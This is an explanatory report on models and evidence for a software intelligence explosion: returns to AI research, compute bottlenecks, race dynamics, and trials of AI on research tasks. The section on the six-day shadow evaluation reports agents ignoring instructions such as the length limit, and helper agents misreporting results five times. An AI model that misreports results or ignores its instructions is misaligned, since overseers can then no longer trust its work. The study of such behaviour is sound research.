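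Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to estimate how much progress it could produce and how quickly. They define full automation as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies research labour by 900.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiplies research labour by 900 but speeds up software progress only about 15-fold. They treat labour and experiment compute as equally important and assume that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The extra researchers therefore speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, while faster thinking, which avoids the duplication, contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. In a separate survey that used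 the same definition of full automation, five researchers gave answers equivalent to about 10 when asked directly and 28 when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

After that initial jump, each doubling time equals the previous one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The new term, p, measures how much adding researchers speeds up research: suddenly doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^p. With no losses, p would be 1 and the formula would match the table above. At their median of 0.3, growth accelerates much less. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 3.5 percent instead of 12 percent.

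| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys, lists of possible savings and the formula above |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past data, adjusted several times by judgement |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
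| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement about duplicated work and the importance of labour |

The simulation draws values from these ranges many times and counts the outcomes. Davidson and Houlden report a chance of about 60 percent that at least three years of AI progress, the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, would fit into one year, and about 20 percent that at least ten years would. For four months, the chances are about 40 and 10 percent. They measure progress at its recent total rate and attribute half of that rate to software, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of total progress.

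The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. If there were no loop and the initial speed-up lasted all year, software would have to improve at 6 times its usual pace to produce three years of total progress, and at 20 times to produce ten. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, the chance of exceeding 6 times is 60 percent and the chance of exceeding 20 times is 17 percent, almost exactly what the full simulation gives. The draws in which the loop accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down.

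The feedback loop matters more for short bursts of progress. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21 percent, about half the reported figure, and ten years in four months would be impossible. The chance of a fast year therefore depends mainly on guesses about the initial speed-up, while the chance of more extreme progress depends on r.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and write that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. Critics replied online that the paper's length and simulation would still mislead readers about how much evidence it contained. One questioned the estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient, asking why the figure could not be 300 or three million.

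A co-author replied that the model is four lines of code, and that writing it down lets other people change the inputs and see how the results change. He accepted that the distance to the ceiling was much more uncertain than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also deleted the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim. The criticism seems right about the ceiling, but it weakens the three-year result less, because even the lowest ceiling in the simulation is six years of progress away.

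In the model, AI 2027 falls towards the fast end of the plausible range. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gives about a 20 percent chance that an explosion would be faster than that scenario's median forecast.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In both Forethought models, the loop starts once AI can do everything a researcher does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. He objects that the standard growth model treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

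Tadepalli splits research into many tasks and tracks AI's capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Research needs all the tasks, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

If only efficiency improves, the humans doing the remaining tasks limit how fast research can go. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can run at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as fast as with humans alone, where α is the automated share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his central value for σ, automating half the tasks caps the speed-up at about 6, and automating 90 percent caps it at about 370. If tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), those caps fall to 2 and 10.

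If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips must cover all of them. Each task gets less computing power, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion therefore requires returns to research effort above 1 both for capability and for the amount of AI labour the chips supply.

To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli used measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of software and research tasks, then finds an AI's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tadepalli combined the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's set, and calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. He counted only the part of the horizon's growth that came from software, since the model holds chips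 fixed.

His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulated cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are noisy. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80 percent of cases. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

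Even this more robust result depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. Ord observes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability. Such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If those abilities matter for research, the 3.45 for capability is too high.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute. It treats the ability to choose better research directions than any human could as only a gain in efficiency, although AI 2027 relies heavily on this ability. But in the model, progress can accelerate without limit even though the automated share never reaches 100 percent, because the human part of the work shrinks quickly enough. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin while people still worked in AI research.

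### The time each round takes

A company improves its AI in rounds, by finding better methods, training a new model and then using that model. Equations like the one for g instead treat improvement as continuous. Ord examined how much this simplification changes the results.

Ord begins with the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^s. (He calls the exponent r, but here r is the returns to research effort, as defined above, and s = 2 − 1/r.) If s is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. This result depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt = A·log(A), the growth rate rises forever and A grows as a double exponential, but A remains finite at every date. Ord finds this form plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows.

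Improving in rounds makes it much harder for A to reach infinity in finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Adding the same small amount each round is then enough, but no improvement is large enough if the total length is infinite.

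He considers it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Quick changes, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out. He therefore expects that progress would speed up as AI took over the work, settle into much faster exponential growth once rounds could not get any shorter, and then level off.

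Exponential growth at a faster rate could still be extreme. Suppose rounds take eight months, four months, two months and one month, and can never take less than a month. After 15 months the company completes 12 rounds a year. If each round doubles efficiency, software improves about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's argument therefore counts strongly against infinite progress by a certain date but only weakly against a fast takeoff. He similarly notes that if AI merely made research run ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

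His analysis also limits what anyone can learn from early measurements. Suppose an AI measure, A, grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at every time t, though many people would take those three months as the start of an explosion towards infinity. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on its whole future course, so a few months of acceleration can neither confirm such an explosion nor rule it out.

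Forethought's researchers are more optimistic that training can keep getting faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make training runs 3 times shorter and the next model effectively 10 times larger. Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a variant of their simulation. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses one extra doubling of efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of efficiency, it now doubles after every six. This hardly changed the simulation's estimated chance of three years of progress in one year.

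That test does not resolve Ord's objection, because training runs in the variant can keep getting shorter for as long as software keeps improving. A minimum length of, for example, two weeks would make little difference at first but would prevent the most extreme bursts.

### Ceilings

Better software can't keep reducing the computing power AI needs forever, so efficiency must eventually stop improving. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a benchmark, estimating that a person's lifetime learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. They assume that training the first AI able to automate its own research takes 10^28 calculations, so efficiency could improve 10,000-fold before AI learns as efficiently as people.

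They then guess how far an ideal learner could surpass a person, whose brain takes in little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant things and can pass on what it knows only through language. In total, they put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. Each factor of ten equals about a year of AI progress at recent rates.

In the simulation, r falls in equal steps as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there. With the median inputs, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered one sixth of the distance to the ceiling, which is less than two years' worth of progress. The median case is therefore a large initial jump, a short period of mild acceleration and then a long slowdown from a high rate of progress.

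The ceiling might also be much closer. Ord lists several possible limits well below the limits of intelligence itself, including the best neural networks can do and the lack of training data about things people never write down. The initial AI may also have flaws that stop the process early. Opinions on this question vary widely. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than a single factor of ten.

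### More chips and other industries

Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. They note that companies would in practice keep buying chips, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than their analysis implies.

In the derivation, if the number of chips grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, software efficiency ends up growing r/(1 − r) times as fast as the number of chips. If r is 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year, software efficiency eventually doubles 2.3 times a year, which is about a fivefold improvement. Steady growth in chips would therefore keep software improving at a steady rate, even though the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate by itself and would otherwise die out.

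Better AI could also improve chip design, and better chips would run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, studies this kind of feedback, in which advances in one field help research in others. According to Tadepalli, AI is one sector in a loop that runs through the whole economy. The paper also examines how the speed of automation matters. When several fields strengthen one another, the loop can accelerate even if no field would on its own.

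This makes a fast takeoff more likely overall but weakens the case for a local one, since chip manufacturers also supply the leader's competitors.

### Models without rivals

None of these models includes two competing companies. Eth and Davidson describe one pool of AI researchers. In their policy advice, they warn that a developer making very fast progress might pull far ahead of the others at short notice, but this warning does not come from their equations. Davidson and Houlden simulate a single developer. Tadepalli shows how one developer would divide its staff and chips among tasks. Ord's equations also follow a single loop, although he expects a wider gap between a leader and its nearest rival. Tadepalli describes the economy-wide model as consisting of sectors, not competing companies.

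We can apply the central result to a race by adding a second company. Suppose two identical companies learn nothing from each other, each needs a month for its first doubling, and one automates its research three months before the other. When the follower automates, the leader's software is about 5 times as efficient as the follower's if r is 0.7, 8 times if r is 1, and 11 times if r is 1.2.

After that the three cases diverge. With an r of 0.7, the leader slows down first, and the follower narrows the gap to a factor of 1.7 by a year after the leader began. With an r of 1, the gap stays at a factor of 8 indefinitely. With an r of 1.2, it reaches a factor of about 55 by the sixth month and keeps growing until software approaches a ceiling. So the threshold that separates a fizzle from an explosion also determines whether a head start shrinks or grows, provided the companies keep their advances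 to themselves.

Leading companies may not be able to keep their advances secret. At an r of 1, a follower that received each of the leader's advances one month late would trail by a factor of 2 instead of 8. Secrecy could also slow the leader down. Researchers estimate r by comparing progress with the number of people in the whole field, so the past record includes discoveries that each company got from others. If the leader had supplied only a fifth of the research labour behind its own recent progress and stopped benefiting from the rest, an eightfold speed-up would fall to about fivefold, using Davidson and Houlden's median for p.

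## What past data say about diminishing returns and the need for compute

AI has not yet replaced a company's entire research staff, so every estimate of r comes from years when people did the work. Researchers compare gains in AI software efficiency with the amount of research that went into them, then assume that the same relationship would hold for automated researchers.

When software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples but research input only doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and if research input quadruples, r is about 0.8. A fairly ordinary mistake in measuring research input can therefore move the estimate of r from below 1 to above it, which changes the prediction from a fizzle to an explosion.

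### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill counted research papers in computer vision, language modelling and reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and reward. They compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how quickly software in each field became more efficient. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which is above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so a fizzle remains possible in both.

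Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if these figures held and no other bottleneck appeared. They averaged the figures for the three fields and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

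This result also depends on how much extra researchers help at any given moment, so an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that r is more reliable than the two numbers used to calculate it. If r stays the same but doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by only 1.23, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, a tenfold acceleration takes about six years. By then software would be a trillion times as efficient, which may be impossible.

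Paper counts are a poor measure of research input because they omit work that spills over from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, and this idea owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves this work out, while a count of all AI papers includes much research that never helped language models. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate.

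Efficiency is also hard to measure. In computer chess, each program has a rating, so researchers can follow progress year by year. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have changed the rate of progress.

Companies also added computing power throughout the period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from software alone. The transformer design, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input tripled each year, r would be about 0.8 at the largest scale and 0.4 at small scale.

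They give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a company with a fixed stock of chips gains nothing from further discoveries, however many AI researchers it has. Real progress probably depends less on scale than this, but any such dependence means past data overstate r for a company that cannot add chips.

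Other omissions make the estimates too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from better tools around the model.

### One company's research budget

Ho and Whitfill also tried to estimate r from staff and compute, using OpenAI's record since it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

1. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff about 2.3-fold.
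2. In 2024 it spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59 percent of the total. A fuller accounting, which counts only research staff and includes their shares in the company, gives about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds.
3. With that weight, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year.
4. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3.2, or about 0.96.

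This is just below the threshold of 1, but the data are far too rough to distinguish it from 1. If efficiency had grown 3.5-fold instead of threefold, r would be about 1.1. The calculation also treats the progress as the result of OpenAI's own spending, though some of it came from universities and competitors.

More importantly, it describes a company that adds people and chips together, whereas a software intelligence explosion adds only AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill adjust for this with the Cobb-Douglas formula effective research = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is experiment compute and L is labour. Under this formula, eight times as many researchers with the same chips do only twice as much effective research.

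The adjustment divides every estimate of r by three. The 0.96 for OpenAI becomes 0.32, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. Even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. If the adjustment is right, past data suggest that a takeoff would fizzle out.

The formula is itself a guess, though. In an online discussion, Whitfill called the Cobb-Douglas case "just an example". The weight of two thirds reflects what OpenAI paid for staff and chips in 2024, and there is little reason to expect it to stay the same once AI does the staff's work.

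### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is exactly 1. At higher values, careful thought can largely replace experiments, while near zero, adding researchers helps little without a matching increase in compute.

The table shows how much effective research increases if labour and compute are equally important at the start and the company then adds AI researchers but no chips.

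| Elasticity of substitution | With 100 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | About 320,000 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, and the feedback loop can sustain itself if r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the same condition applies to the reduced r that Ho and Whitfill calculate. If it is below 1, effective research has a ceiling and the loop eventually fades, unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks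 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that exception fairly implausible.

The row for 0.9 shows that the ceiling on research speed can be very high. Research that ran dozens of times faster before levelling off could still transform AI within a year. To prevent a fast takeoff and not just an endless one, compute has to be a fairly strict requirement, with an elasticity well below 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

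They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this result, compute would not prevent an explosion.

But experiments may have had to grow along with the models, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its total research compute. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, so the estimate is best read as close to zero, meaning that extra researchers are nearly useless without more compute.

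The contrast persisted when they changed the data:

| Data | Elasticity using total research compute | Elasticity using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is true of the near-frontier column, but pricing compute differently lowers the other estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, though the margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

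The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would have little effect on the first set of estimates. In the near-frontier version, however, a constant ratio implies that the number of experiments companies could run never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, which helps explain its close fit.

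Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data are better for the one that uses total compute. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. Choosing between the versions depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the models, which 27 observations of company budgets can't settle.

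Better extrapolation from small runs could ease the need for compute. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that this one-time gain doesn't change whether an explosion is possible; for that, AI researchers would have to keep shrinking the experiments they need. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem either, because they stretch the compute for experiments and for training by the same factor.

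The answer also affects how concentrated a takeoff would be. If experiments limit progress, a company gains little from being first to automate its researchers, and a rival with more chips could overtake it. If labour can replace experiments, a company with fairly few chips but slightly better AI could keep extending its lead. Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't show whether that was starting to happen, because they adjust for lasting productivity differences between the four companies and assume the same elasticity for all of them.

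### How much research can happen at once

Even with unlimited chips, researchers could not do everything at once, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to finish. The standard growth formula leaves this out, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress immediately. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper on this problem by the economist Philip Trammell, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. They add that economists have tested such formulas on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

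Ho and Whitfill describe Trammell's proposed remedy of treating research input and the current quality of software as complements. A simple version sets the pace of progress at AR/(A + R), where A is software quality and R is research input. If both start at 1, software grows at half its maximum rate. Raising R to 100 brings growth to 99 percent of the maximum, so a hundredfold increase in research less than doubles the pace.

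Such a limit would matter most at full automation, when Aschenbrenner expects a company to go from hundreds of researchers to 100 million. It might make little difference while the research workforce is growing slowly. Ho and Whitfill warn that the extra term makes the formula harder to estimate, so nobody knows how tight the limit is.

### Whether today's loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by a team of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, avoids some of these problems by examining how much each improvement in AI already adds to research. It considers whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more human labour or training compute, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration.

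Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **The return to research.** Efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research input does too, so this is 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Past models gained about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms help just as much.
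- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportion by which one extra ECI point raises a company's research effort. Since the other two multiply to 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

They have almost no direct evidence for the last quantity, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

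Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. At 9 percent per point, that increases research effort by about 48 percent. With a return of 1, research effort would have to double to keep efficiency growing at the same pace, so 9 percent is too little, and each round of the loop is weaker than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9 percent too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Labour is only one part of research, so a fourfold increase in productivity on human tasks raises total research productivity less than fourfold. Both points strengthen their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

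Other parts of the calculation could reverse it. The paper lists several published estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the threshold changes with each:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold (pre-training, used in the calculation) | 1 | 15 percent |
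| 3.5-fold (all AI software) | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold (all AI software, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7 percent |

At the highest figure, 9 percent would be enough. But a broader measure of efficiency should go with a broader measure of research input, including what companies spend on data, and there are few estimates of that.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, so it may understate the recent return. If AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first 10 of the 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, the recent return would be about 18 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot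 rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If training costs were split equally between two processes and AI could improve only one, making that process a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest. On this view, a company could see a dramatic burst of progress that ended when the easy improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could become much better at narrow tasks such as optimising code long before its broader abilities caught up.

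### Naam's larger gap

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of only about 1.8.

Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts reports of AI's usefulness. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, not four. Over the same 16 points, those gains work out to 2 to 4 percent per point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

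Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, reduces Naam's case to four arguments in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*:

1. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of research.
2. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
3. Faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money.
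4. AI progress has not yet accelerated.

The second argument is the weakest. Diminishing returns make each discovery harder, but the same gain in AI capability can speed up research more when fewer tasks are left for humans. In the strictest case of Tadepalli's model, where tasks cannot replace one another, going from 50 to 55 percent automation raises the limit on research speed by only about a tenth, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that the return to capability is rising. Whitfill and Wu could not establish whether exponentially more compute is needed.

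The first and last arguments concern the situation in September 2026 and could quickly go out of date. In its November assessment of Anthropic, quoted by Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration there, which already challenges the last argument. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Their finding makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because r already accounts for this effect. Ho and Whitfill's averaged estimates also imply that ideas get harder to find, yet r still comes out above 1.

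### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If groups with little compute find nearly as many improvements as groups with more, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. An experiment at the largest scale would need enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

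Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies assign random amounts of labour as well as compute to research teams, using AI workers in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would add 20 percent and doubling both would add 90 percent, the two are strong complements. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost as much as doubling both, compute is less of an obstacle.

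Outsiders don't know how AI companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI workers, and they have few reliable figures for training compute since 2024. Much of this information is already in company accounts, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it in a standard form. Partial disclosures are hard to use. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues could not use this to measure the growth of research input because they did not know how large the share had become. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would hardly affect their calculation, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would mean that AI labour had become one of the largest costs of the company's research.

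## Experiments that test AI systems on AI research

The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would show how much a company gains from extra researchers when its compute is fixed. Published experiments mostly test simpler things, such as whether AI makes skilled people faster and whether an AI agent can do research without them. They don't measure r, but they help identify which parts of a researcher's job AI can already take over.

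### Developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. On average, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

They therefore overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues derived their figure of 9 percent per ECI point from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the staff overestimated by the same factor, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, or 6 percent per point, less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs in the main calculation. The staff were using much better AI, though, so their errors may have been quite different.

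METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks now tended to take less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Effect of AI on time per task | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the original developers | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
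| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. But METR thinks the raw results understate AI's help, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

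For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each, so it saves nine hours out of 40, or 22.5 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no saving.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the assumptions. One estimate of 20 percent used values chosen to favour a high speed-up. All these estimates are far below a fourfold speed-up, but the trial missed the most enthusiastic AI users, and AI has improved since.

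METR is considering other designs, such as short, intensive trials with higher pay, or assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit people willing to give up AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could run a whole research project, including deciding what to build. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

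The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about how well people can control the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from the data that a prediction model can handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on AI usage, separate credits for experiments, its own computer and web access. The team extended the deadline from five days to six.

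The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than the team's collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

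The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong once those ideas ran into difficulty.

The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests with artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it gave up on building a detector and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

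Both agents could ask another AI to review their drafts as a conference referee would, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Many of the AI reviewer's criticisms matched those the human experts made later, but it listed serious flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

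They also managed their time and money badly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. As the days went by they ignored more of their instructions, including the limit on the paper's length, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject both papers.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and found no sign that they had hidden or invented results to make a paper look better. The agents withdrew their more impressive early claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught the error each time.

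### How far to trust the rejections

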